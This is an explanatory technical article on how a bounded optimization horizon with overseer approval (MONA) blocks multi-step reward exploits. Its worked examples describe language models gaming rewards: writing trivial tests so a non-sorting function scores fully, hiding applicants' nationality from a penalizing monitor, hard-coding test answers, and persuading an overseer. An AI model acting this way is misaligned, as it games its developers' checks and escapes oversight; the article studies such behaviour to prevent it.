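# How long reward exploits take to set up, and what a bounded optimization horizon rules out

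## What is a reward exploit, and what does it mean to optimize over k steps?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule assigns the result a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The scoring rule rarely captures everything the designer wants, so the system can earn high reward through behaviour the designer does not want. Such behaviour is called a reward exploit, or reward hack.

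Some exploits take more than one action. Suppose a language model has to solve programming problems in two turns. In the first turn it writes ten tests for the program, and a grader checks whether each test is valid and correct. In the second turn it writes the program, and its score is the share of its own tests that the program passes. One problem is to write a function that sorts a list. The model writes the same test ten times, always with a list that is already in order, and then writes a function that returns its input unchanged. All ten tests are correct and the program passes them all, so the model gets a full score for a function that doesn't sort.

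*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, ICML 2025) reports that a language model learned this pair of moves, including the already-sorted list. The title is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method meant to remove the incentive for exploits like this one. Writing the trivial tests is the exploit's setup, the earlier action that makes an undeserved reward possible later. The full marks for the program are the payoff.

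### How late reward reaches early actions

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard description, in which an agent interacts with an environment and chooses each action by a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed so far to what it does next. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. One run of a task from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is the return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

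Many systems discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives j steps later by γ^j, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps later counts as 0.86.

A common family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A_0\, g_0 + A_1\, g_1 + A_2\, g_2 + \dots\right], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

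which *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives in a more compact form. The sum has one term for each step of the episode, and 𝔼 stands for the average over many episodes. π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy picks action a_t in situation s_t, and g_t, the gradient of its logarithm, is the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely. A_t, the advantage, is the weight on that change: positive if things went better than expected after the action, negative if they went worse. How far back a reward travels depends entirely on how the algorithm computes A_t. Ordinary RL computes it from all the reward that follows in the episode, so that a reward at the last step changes the probability of the first action.

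For example, suppose the grader gives the test-writing model 0.9 for either careful or trivial tests, because it checks only whether the tests are correct, not how much they cover. The model's program then passes 60% of the careful tests, for a reward of 0.6, or all of the trivial ones, for a reward of 1. Ordinary RL without discounting credits the first turn with 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 if the tests were careful and 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 if they were trivial. The model therefore learns to write trivial tests, even though the grader scored both kinds equally.

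Algorithms differ in the route by which the late reward gets back. REINFORCE and GRPO, two widely used methods, simply assign one shared weight to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the episode, as Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, explains in a survey of the subject. A wrong move at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct moves after it. Other methods learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, work with a single reward at the end of the episode and no discounting, and pass credit from turn to turn by the rule

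$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$$

Here δ_t is the change in estimated value over turn t, with the final reward added at the last turn, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Lowering λ does not stop late reward from affecting earlier turns. Even at λ = 0, where each turn gets only its own δ_t, the value estimate at the end of the turn includes the reward predicted for all later turns.

Learning from late reward is still hard. A late reward gives a weak, high-variance signal for early decisions, which *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* describes as a long-standing obstacle. This noise slows learning but does not change the incentive.

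### What counts as a step

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as one action by the agent, ended by a reward or by a response from the environment that the agent can react to. A step could be, for example, a turn of dialogue or a single request to a web server. *Agent-R1* (2025), a software framework for training language-model agents, uses nearly the same unit: one round of observation, model action and environment update.

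Other work counts each token as an action. Zhang reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes an average of about 23,000 tokens for a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. Each of those tokens would be an action, but the whole answer is one step under the definition in *MONA*, since nothing outside the model responds until the answer is complete. For agents that repair software, Zhang cites a setup with an average of about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. A horizon of ten steps would cover ten turns of such an episode if each turn is a step, but only part of a sentence if each token is a step.

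With steps defined this way, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, which succeeds within one action, from multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two actions that are all necessary and none sufficient alone. The sorted-list trick is multi-step. Writing ten trivial tests earns nothing extra if the model then writes an honest program that would have passed careful tests too, and a function that returns its input unchanged would fail careful tests. The same task also has a single-step exploit that needs no preparation in the first turn. In the second turn, the model can read whatever tests it finds and write a program that looks up the expected answer to each.

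Whether an exploit counts as single-step or multi-step depends on where the designer draws the boundaries between steps. If the model wrote the tests and the program in one message and only then received its rewards, the sorted-list trick would be a single-step exploit too.

### The optimization horizon

An optimization horizon limits how much later reward an action gets credit for. Let k be the number of rewards that training credits to an action, counted from the action's own step. Leaving discounting aside, the action at step t then gets credit for

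$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+k-1}$$

and for nothing after that. With k = 1 an action gets credit only for its own reward. With k at least as large as the number of steps in the episode, this is ordinary RL again. In the two-turn example, k = 1 credits the first turn with 0.9 whichever tests the model writes, while k = 2 brings back the comparison of 1.5 with 1.9.

The delay d of an exploit is the number of steps from a setup action to its payoff. Because k includes the action's own step, the payoff falls within the horizon when d ≤ k − 1. The test-writing exploit has a delay of one step, so a horizon of two steps is enough to reach it.

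Sources count steps differently, so it is easy to be off by one. *MONA* uses two conventions. Its formula for M-step myopia sums the rewards from step i to step i + M, which is M + 1 rewards, so k = M + 1 and the fully myopic case would be M = 0. Its appendix on implementation calls M = 1 the fully myopic case and M = T, the full length of the episode, ordinary RL, so k = M. The horizons on the axes of the paper's gridworld plots follow the appendix.

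A cutoff at k steps also differs from a strong discount. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that a discount factor γ makes roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps count, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9. But the weight on later rewards shrinks without reaching zero, so a large enough reward can make up for the discount. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives twenty steps later still counts as about 12, while with k = 10 it counts as zero. The two methods are equivalent only when γ = 0 and k = 1, because then only an action's immediate reward counts.

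Adding the cutoff can take only a small change to the training code. In their language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues let the agent play the whole episode as usual, then split the record into one-step episodes and ran the normal policy-gradient update on those.

### Approval

A short horizon on its own would prevent an agent from learning most long tasks. In the setting of Ren and colleagues, the reward is zero until the end of the episode. An agent trained with k = 1 over 64 turns therefore gets no signal for the first 63, so it has no reason to open the right file at turn 5 so that it can fix the fault at turn 60.

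MONA fills the gap with approval, a reward for an action based on an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives it without seeing what actually follows. The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents. Writing r^I for the immediate reward from the environment and r^A for the approval, the MONA objective is

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \,\right]$$

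The agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval, without counting reward from later steps. In the test-writing task, the grader's score for the tests serves as the approval, since good tests are useful only for the program that comes afterwards.

In a companion blog post, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as a choice between two sources of foresight. An agent can learn to take actions that help later either because training credits those actions with later rewards ("foresight-via-optimization"), or because whoever sets the reward has already considered the future ("foresight-via-reward"). Foresight-via-optimization can discover strategies that no human anticipated, good or bad. Foresight-via-reward favours only actions whose usefulness the overseer can see, though the agent may still propose something the overseer would not have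 thought of and explain why it would work.

How much an agent can achieve this way depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about idealized cases. If the approval for an action equals the expected future return when the best possible policy takes over afterward, then maximizing immediate reward plus approval at each step solves the Bellman equation for an optimal policy, so the one-step agent is optimal over the whole task. If the approval instead equals the expected future return when a human expert takes over, the agent earns at least as much as the expert from every starting point, because at each step it either does what the expert would do or chooses an action with a higher expected return, assuming the expert takes over afterward. Both results concern reward as measured, and a real overseer can only roughly estimate either expected return.

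When the horizon is longer than one step, the approval can be added at different points. The formula for M-step myopia adds it once, after the last reward in the window. In the gridworld experiments, Farquhar and colleagues added it to the reward at every step.

Approval does not shorten the horizon by itself. If an overseer scores every step but ordinary RL then adds up the scores over the episode, the first turn still gets credit for the last turn's score. In the discussion under the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues point out that their main comparisons gave MONA and ordinary RL the same feedback and changed only whether later rewards flowed back to earlier steps. Barring the overseer from looking at outcomes matters just as much. If the overseer waited for the end of the episode and included the final reward in its approval for the first action, the result would be equivalent to ordinary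 RL.

### Task length, planning ability and horizon

The optimization horizon k is separate from the length of the task, which is the number of steps in an episode. At k = 1, the agent still goes through all 64 turns of a 64-turn repair job, but training treats each turn as a separate decision.

A model trained with a small k may still be able to think ahead, because a language model picks up much of its ability to plan before any RL takes place. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare this to the way a system trained only to predict the next word can write whole paragraphs by imitating patterns that planning beings produced. The early chatbots that companies trained on human ratings were rewarded for single responses, which is a horizon of one step, and such a chatbot can still draw up a schedule for a month's work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), an independent follow-up, describes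 MONA as restricting the agent to "a short planning horizon". This is a fair description of the training objective but a misleading one of the agent, because a model trained with k = 1 may be able to foresee a payoff ten steps away, even though it gets no credit in training for setting that payoff up.

An agent can also set up distant rewards without planning when it acts. In a small simulated world, its policy can be a table that lists one action for each situation, and the agent only has to look up what to do. If training credited each action with the reward from the next fifty steps, the table will include first moves that are useful only because they lead to reward dozens of steps later.

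## Why would a horizon of k steps block exploits that take longer to pay off?

A move whose only use is to make a later reward possible usually lowers the agent's reward at the time, either because it takes up a step the agent could have spent on the task or because an overseer finds it odd and scores it a little lower than the ordinary next move. Daniel Filan, who interviewed David Lindner about MONA on the podcast AXRP, compares such a setup to an investment in which the agent gives up some reward now to collect a lot of undeserved reward later. Training with a short horizon counts the reward the agent gives up but not the reward it would gain later.

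### The inequality

Suppose that at some step the agent can take either the intended action or a setup action. Let c be the amount by which the setup action falls short of the intended one in near-term reward and approval, and let G be the extra reward it brings d steps later. Ordinary RL with a discount factor γ favours the setup action when

$$\gamma^d G > c$$

Training with a horizon of k steps and no discounting favours it only when

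$$d \le k-1 \quad \text{and} \quad G > c$$

If the payoff G arrives after the horizon, the setup action gets c less credit than the intended action, whether G is 1 or a million.

The same thing is visible in the policy-gradient update. Take a policy that picks the setup action with probability p and the intended action otherwise. On average, an update shifts the odds towards the setup action by an amount proportional to

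$$p(1-p)\left(G \cdot \mathbf{1}[d \le k-1] - c\right)$$

where the term in square brackets counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 if it doesn't. Beyond the horizon G drops out, so it doesn't matter how often the agent tries the exploit during training and collects the payoff. Farquhar and colleagues confirm that their models did try multi-step exploits while training with MONA, yet did not learn them.

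Training still rewards the action that collects the payoff. If a programming model trained with k = 1 happens to write trivial tests, it gets full reward for the trivial program that passes them. It can learn to exploit trivial tests when it finds them, but it has no incentive to write them.

The horizon also changes how much an overseer has to know. Under ordinary RL, an overseer who wants to discourage a setup action must penalize it by more than the discounted gain, which is hard without a rough idea of that gain. If the payoff lies beyond the horizon, the overseer only has to score the intended action reliably higher, by any margin. In the test-writing task, Farquhar and colleagues gave the tests' score a tenth of the weight of the program's score. A grader who scored trivial tests 0.3 lower than careful ones would therefore take only 0.03 off the total. If trivial tests raise the program's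 score from 0.6 to 1, ordinary RL still favours them, because the gain of 0.4 is larger than the 0.03 penalty. With k = 1, the program's later score doesn't affect how the tests are rewarded, so the 0.03 penalty is enough to favour careful tests.

The argument depends on that margin. In the interview with Filan, Lindner says the language model that graded the tests was told to check correctness but probably also had some bias towards more comprehensive tests. He thinks this is the main reason the MONA-trained model did not write trivial ones. If the grader had scored both kinds equally, c would have been 0 and training would not have changed which kind the model tended to write. If an overseer scores the setup action higher than the intended one, c is negative and training favours the setup action even at k = 1. This is one way a model can learn a long exploit despite a short horizon.

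### An honest route and an exploit

The costs and gains of a longer exploit are spread over several steps, so it is easier to compare running totals. The example here takes its rewards from Camera Dropbox, a small gridworld used by Farquhar and colleagues. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. The designer wants the agent to deliver one box, but the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

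Suppose the honest route delivers its box at step 3 and the exploit delivers its two boxes at steps 5 and 7. Over the whole episode, the honest route earns 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 and the exploit earns 2 − 0.07 = 1.93. The table gives the reward that training credits to the first move of each route if the agent then follows that route to the end.

| Horizon k | Honest route | Exploit | Favoured first move |
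|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | neither |
| 2 | −0.02 | −0.02 | neither |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.03 | honest |
| 4 | 0.97 | −0.04 | honest |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | honest |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | honest |
| 7 or more | 0.97 | 1.93 | exploit |

With k = 1 or 2, every first move gets the same credit, so without approval the agent learns nothing about how to begin. It could learn to push a box in if it happened to get close enough, but it wouldn't learn to head there. It commits no exploit only because it hasn't learned the task. A similar explanation may apply to one result in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, where agents trained with learned approval did no reward hacking. The paper lists among its limitations that the learned overseers may have been too weak to give a useful training signal.

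From k = 3 to k = 6, training favours the honest route. At k = 5 the window includes the exploit's first box, but this box arrives two steps later than the honest one, so the exploit totals 0.95 and the honest route 0.97. After six steps the exploit is 0.03 behind, and on the seventh step its second box adds 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. In the inequality, c is 0.03, G is 0.99 and the delay from the first move is six steps, so the required horizon is 7. An exploit can therefore earn reward well before its required horizon, as long as its running total stays below the honest route's.

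The required horizon also depends on how long the honest route takes. If the honest route took six steps instead of three, training with k = 5 would credit its first move with −0.05 and the exploit's first move with 0.95. At k = 6 both would get 0.94, and at k = 7 the exploit's first move would get much more credit. Without approval, no horizon would then favour the honest first move. The gap between k = 3 and k = 6 in the table exists because the honest route pays off sooner than the exploit.

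Approval removes the need for such a gap. Suppose an overseer adds 0.1 for each of the three steps of the honest route and nothing for any step of the exploit. With k = 1, the honest first move gets 0.09 and the exploit's first move gets −0.01, so the agent learns to start on the honest route. Under ordinary RL with the same approval, the honest route would get 1.27 and the exploit would still get 1.93. For the honest route to score higher, the overseer would have to add more than 0.96 in total approval over the three steps, because the agent gains 0.96 by cheating.

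### The theorem on control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version of the argument that needs no numbers. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect with three types of node: decisions, utilities (the quantities whose sum the agent maximizes) and everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

The notion of an incentive comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. Roughly, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision matters to its utility through the effect on X. The formal condition is that for every optimal policy π*,

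$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,]$$

Here pa^D is what the agent observes before it decides, and U is its total utility. U_{X_d} is the utility it would get if X took the value that some decision d would give it, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually makes. If this substitution changes expected utility, the agent can affect its utility through X.

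Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect how often the user clicks. A system that maximizes clicks may gain from changing the user's opinions, for instance because a more emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. They remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the system gains nothing from it. Farquhar and colleagues describe this example as a special case of MONA that uses only approval and no reward from the environment.

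Everitt and colleagues prove that in a diagram with a single decision D, some choice of probabilities and rewards produces a control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from D through X to a utility node. Without such a path, the incentive can't arise, whatever the probabilities and rewards are.

Theorem 3.1 in *MONA* applies this to an action a_i in an episode of T steps. In the paper's diagram, s_i is the situation the action leads to. An agent trained with ordinary RL has a control incentive on every situation from s_i to s_T and every reward from r_i to r_T. A MONA agent has a control incentive only on s_i, the immediate reward and the approval for that action.

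The proof is short. Under ordinary RL, every later reward r_j is a utility node, and the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

leads to it from the action. Every later situation and every later reward lies on such a path, so the agent can have an incentive to control any of them. Under MONA, the only utility nodes for the decision a_i are its immediate reward and its approval. The arrows into the future are still there, because the action still affects what happens later. But later rewards are no longer utility nodes for this decision, and no arrow leads from them or from later situations back to one. The required path is missing, and so is the incentive.

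If the approval depended on the outcome, an arrow would run from the later situations to the approval, and the path would be back.

The theorem also covers only incentives. Everitt and colleagues point out that control incentives don't include side effects, so all the best policies might affect X in the same way even though no utility depends on X. An agent with no incentive to prepare an exploit could still prepare one by accident. The path criterion also can't compare the strength of incentives. It shows that a payoff beyond the horizon creates no incentive, but the inequality is needed to determine whether a payoff inside the horizon outweighs what the agent gives up for it.

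### Horizons longer than one step

Theorem 3.1 covers only the one-step case. It uses a result by Everitt and colleagues for diagrams with a single decision, which we can apply to an episode with many decisions only if we fix in advance how the agent will act later. Under that assumption, the proof extends easily to a horizon of k steps. The utility nodes for action a_i are then the rewards r_i to r_{i+k−1}. Because causes precede their effects, no path from a_i can pass through a reward after r_{i+k−1} and return to one of these.

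In practice, training also shapes the later actions. With k = 2, the action at step 1 gets credit for the rewards at steps 1 and 2. The reward at step 2 depends on the agent's action at step 2, which is trained on the rewards at steps 2 and 3. The reward at step 3 can therefore change how the agent acts at step 2, which can change the credit for the action at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated coupling whose impact is hard to predict. They expect it to be more benign than direct optimization for the later reward, but they don't prove it.

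Training each action on a fixed number of rewards keeps a late reward from being passed back to the first action through a chain of overlapping windows. In the example with k = 2, the reward at step 3 never enters the credit for the action at step 1. It can raise that credit only if the change it causes at step 2 also happens to raise the reward at step 2. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) describes how the horizon would extend for an investor who plans only up to a horizon that moves forward each day. If the investor took into account tomorrow's decision and everything that matters to it, today's plan would have to reach one day further, and repeating this step would move the horizon into the distant future.

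Another way to compute the k-step values avoids the coupling within a window. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate value function for each horizon h, and build each one from the next shorter:

$$q^h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \max_{a'} q^{h-1}(s',a') \,\right], \qquad q^0 = 0$$

Discounting is omitted here, and s' is the next state. The one-step value is the immediate reward. The two-step value adds the best one-step value available from the next state, and so on, so the h-step value sums exactly h rewards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses the same count, which matches k as defined above. Because q^0 = 0, the values include no estimate of reward beyond the horizon. The gridworld agents of Farquhar and colleagues learned by this kind of calculation,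 with k rounds of value iteration for a horizon of k.

However, such an agent applies the full horizon afresh at every step, which can lead it to abandon its own plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an extreme case. At each step, an agent with a horizon of two can either collect a reward or wait for a slightly larger one: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third. At the first step, its best plan is to wait and then collect 2/3. At the second step, the 3/4 reward is within its horizon, so its best plan is again to wait. The same happens at every later step, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious problems of this kind seem rare in practice, for example in game programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. A sliding window therefore determines which rewards count for each action, but it doesn't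 make the agent's behaviour over a whole episode easy to predict.

### Sliding windows, blocks and discounting

So far the horizon has been a sliding window that restarts at every action. A developer could instead cut the episode into blocks of k steps and treat each block as a separate episode. The two methods are the same at k = 1 but differ at larger k, because an action near the end of a block gets credit for fewer rewards than one at the start. The last action in a block gets credit only for its own reward.

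An exploit with delay d then works only if the setup and the payoff fall within the same block. Of the k positions at which the setup action could fall, k − d leave enough room for the payoff. If the position is random, the share of cases in which training connects the two is

$$\frac{k-d}{k} \quad \text{for } d < k$$

and zero for longer delays. With blocks of ten steps, a payoff three steps after the setup counts in 70% of cases, and a payoff nine steps after it in only 10%.

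This weakens the incentive for exploits that nearly fill the horizon, but doesn't remove it. If the agent can't tell where the blocks begin, training favours an exploit whenever its average credit exceeds the lost reward c, so an exploit with a delay of nine steps is still favoured if G is more than ten times c. And if the blocks always start at the same steps, such as 1, 11 and 21, an agent that can count its steps can learn to begin the exploit right after a boundary, where the whole payoff counts.

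Another advantage of blocks is that all the actions in a block work towards the same end point, so the plan that is best at the start remains best later in the block. Lattimore and Hutter call a fixed end point time-consistent, unlike a sliding window. The drawback is that actions just before a boundary get no credit for useful preparation either, and honest behaviour there depends more on approval.

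Since discounting has no cutoff, its protection depends on how large the gain is relative to the cost. Solving the inequality for d shows that ordinary RL favours the setup action whenever

$$d < \frac{\ln(G/c)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.9, a gain of G = 100 outweighs an immediate loss of c = 1 if the gain arrives within 43 steps. Its discounted value is 1.08 at 43 steps and 0.97 at 44. With γ = 0.99, the same gain outweighs the loss up to 458 steps ahead. Each time G grows tenfold relative to c, an exploit can take about 22 more steps at γ = 0.9 and still be favoured.

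If rewards are bounded, discounting does set a limit of sorts on how delayed an exploit's reward can be. When no single reward exceeds R, everything that arrives d or more steps later is worth at most γ^d R/(1 − γ). De Asis and colleagues use this bound to show how closely a fixed horizon approximates an unlimited one. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, a setup action that gives up 0.01 of immediate reward can't be worthwhile if all the reward it leads to comes more than 65 steps later. If the setup gives up no reward, there is no limit. To rely on discounting, a developer would therefore need to know the largest possible reward and the smallest amount of reward a setup could give up, which a window of k steps doesn't require.

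This table compares the average credit a setup action gets for a payoff of 1, using a window and blocks of k = 10 steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

| Delay d | Sliding window | Blocks, random position | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 43 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

For delays shorter than the horizon, the sliding window gives the least protection of the three. A setup that gives up half a unit of reward to gain one unit nine steps later is worthwhile with the window, but not with discounting at 0.9, which reduces the later gain to 0.39 units. A developer could combine the two by discounting the rewards inside the window, and the formula for M-step myopia in *MONA* includes a discount factor.

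None of the three methods supports honest long-term plans either. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

### Exploits with a shorter delay

A sliding window has no effect on exploits that pay off inside it. If the delay is at most k − 1 and the exploit gains more reward than its setup gives up, training with horizon k favours the setup just as ordinary undiscounted RL does. In the gridworld example, raising k from 6 to 7 switches the favoured behaviour from honest to the full exploit, with no partial exploit in between that might serve as a warning.

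Single-step exploits pay off immediately, so no horizon blocks them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what fits their beliefs instead of what is true. Another example is writing a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. Lindner says in the interview with Filan that the model sometimes wrote such programs, and that the team countered this by penalizing long programs. He says it happened more often with ordinary RL than with MONA, but he can't explain why.

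*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows how readily such exploits appear with a horizon of one. A language model wrote a single reply to a given conversation, and a reward model scored it. During training, the scores kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, first improved and then declined. The researchers then trained the model on whole conversations, using the average score of its replies as the reward, and got similar curves. The model developed some of the same habits in both cases, including stacking several questions in one reply and framing questions as a choice between options. Each of these habits raises the score of the reply that contains it, so a shorter horizon could not have removed the incentive.

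An agent can exploit approval within a single step. Under Theorem 3.1, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval for its current action, for example by making the action look more useful than it is. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores the action can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because a persuasive explanation earns approval immediately, even if the plan is bad.

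## When is a long exploit learned despite a short horizon?

A horizon of k steps removes one reason to set up a long exploit, the reward at the end of it, but the agent may still take the same actions for some other reason. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step exploits, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix called "No Guarantees" that an agent might commit them anyway, even if training finds the best possible policy.

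### Setups that earn reward for another reason

In the simplest case, a setup action also earns high reward within the horizon. The agent takes it for that reward and is then closer to the exploit's payoff. If the remaining steps fit within the horizon, the agent learns to finish the exploit.

A version of Camera Dropbox could have one of the two boxes in a narrow passage, so that the agent has to push it aside before delivering the other. The quickest place to leave it is right in front of the camera, so an agent whose horizon reaches the first delivery leaves it there. Because the box blocks the camera's view, the episode continues after the agent delivers the other box. The blocking box is now a few steps from the hole, so even a short horizon is enough for the agent to learn to push that one in too.

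Farquhar and colleagues reply that finding an exploit by accident is much less dangerous than optimizing for it. They argue that long exploits that look good but are undesirable are hard to find in the real world, and that an agent with a short horizon is very unlikely to find and use one without explicit planning.

How far this reply holds depends on why the agent makes the setup. Suppose it does so by chance in 2% of episodes, and at first collects the payoff in 5% of those, so the full exploit occurs in 0.1% of episodes. Training with a short horizon rewards collecting the payoff, so the 5% can climb to nearly 100%. The full exploit then occurs in almost 2% of episodes, about twenty times as often as before, but it can't become more common than that because nothing in training makes the setup more frequent. Under ordinary RL, the payoff reinforces the setup too, and the agent can end up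 exploiting nearly every episode.

If the setup earns short-term reward of its own, as in the narrow passage, training raises the 2% as well, and the exploit can become as common as under ordinary RL. The reply therefore depends on such coincidences being rare. They probably are for a long setup made of unrelated actions, because each action whose payoff lies beyond the horizon needs its own coincidence. If each of five such actions has a one in ten chance of being the best-scored option at the time, all five will be the best-scored option in one case in 100,000.

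The chances are not independent, however, when one resource serves many purposes. An agent that collects passwords and permissions because they speed up its honest work has also done most of the setup for changing its own score. An exploit also needs fewer coincidences if it earns reward in stages, or if someone else has already done the setup.

### Setups that cost nothing

If a setup costs the agent no reward, so that c is zero, the model's existing habits decide whether it makes the setup.

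In their interview, Filan asked Lindner why a model trained with k = 1 wouldn't write trivial tests if the grader checked only whether tests were correct, since trivial tests would score as well as careful ones. Lindner agreed that nothing would push the model away from trivial tests in that case, but he expected it to keep writing ordinary tests because it tends to do so at the start. Filan found this less obvious, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner granted that some reward for simplicity could lead the model to write them. The team hadn't run a version in which only correctness counted.

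Filan concluded that if overseers rewarded preparation for an exploit as much as normal work, he would have to care a lot about what models are likely to try first. Lindner replied that this case is unrealistic. Even a person who can't judge tests perfectly would find ten identical tests odd, and the grader imitates this by scoring better tests slightly higher. He added that ordinary RL used the same grader and did lead to the exploit.

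The comparison shows that the horizon made the difference in that experiment. It doesn't show what would happen with a truly indifferent overseer, where the outcome would depend on the starting model. The experiment's starting model was also unusual, because Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They did this so that RL would have something to improve, and they believe it subtly affected the model's exploration.

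Another of their experiments shows how strong prior habits can be. A language model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. With ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality indirectly, such as by describing the same finances in a more doubtful tone.

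In one run the team accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality instead of mentioning it openly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid the subject before RL began. A habit that persists despite a direct reward for breaking it can also persist when the reward is neutral. This is reassuring if the model starts with good habits, but a model that starts with a habit of preparing exploits may keep that habit too.

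A habit can still change when the reward is neutral toward it. The average update is zero, but noise in individual updates can push the model either way. Training on other steps can also change the habit, because the same network produces every step. In the test-writing task, a penalty on long programs might teach the model to prefer short code in general, and so to write shorter and simpler tests, even though the tests earn no reward for being short.

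### Returns that rise and fall with the horizon

A small example by Farquhar and colleagues shows why a horizon of k does not always exclude exploits with a delay longer than k, and why a shorter horizon is not always safer than a longer one.

The agent makes one choice, up or down, and then collects three rewards in a row. The upper path gives 1, −10 and 100, and the lower path gives −1, 10 and −100. The table shows the credit for each choice.

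| Horizon k | Up | Down | Choice | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | up | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | down | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | up | 91 |

With a horizon of one step, the agent goes up because 1 is more than −1, and it gets the best return by luck. With a horizon of two, it also counts the next rewards, −10 after going up and 10 after going down, so it goes down and gets the worst return. The agent gets the best return without relying on luck only at k = 3, when the horizon covers the whole episode.

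Farquhar and colleagues use the example to show that a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, but it also applies to exploits. Suppose the reward of 100 at the end of the upper path is undeserved, and the designer wants the agent to go down. Training then favours the exploit at k = 1 and k = 3, but not at k = 2. The required horizon is the smallest k at which training favours the exploit, so it is 1 here, even though the payoff comes two steps after the choice.

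In general, let D_k be the exploit's total reward over the first k steps minus that of the intended route. If the agent follows each route to the end, training with horizon k favours the exploit's first move exactly when

$$D_k > 0$$

D_k can change sign more than once. In this example it is 2, then −18, then 182. In the earlier gridworld example it was zero or negative up to k = 6 and positive from k = 7, which gave a single threshold. A proof that a horizon excludes an exploit has to assume that the exploit isn't ahead of the intended route when the horizon ends. Whether that is true depends on the environment and on the overseer's approval, and a designer can't check it for an exploit nobody has discovered.

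Finding no exploit in a training run at k = 2 doesn't establish that k = 1 is safe, although most people would expect the shorter horizon to be safer.

A weaker claim still holds, which is that late rewards don't affect what a one-step agent learns. The agent goes up because of the immediate reward of 1, and it would still go up if the later reward were −100 instead of 100. If late rewards are unrelated to early ones across many environments, such an agent will run into large late payoffs and large late losses about equally often, whereas ordinary RL would select for the payoffs.

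### Later rewards that act through later actions

When k is larger than 1, the coupling between steps can also make a setup attractive, because a reward beyond the horizon changes how the agent acts later. Farquhar and colleagues don't give an example, so here is one for k = 2.

At step 1 the agent can make an honest move, which leads to a total of 0.3 over steps 1 and 2, or a setup move, which earns nothing at once. After the setup move it has two options at step 2:

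- Option A earns 0.5 immediately.
- Option B earns nothing immediately but brings 0.6 at step 3.

Training credits the action at step 2 with the rewards from steps 2 and 3, so the agent learns to choose B. Training then credits the setup move with a reward of 0, so the agent learns to prefer the honest move.

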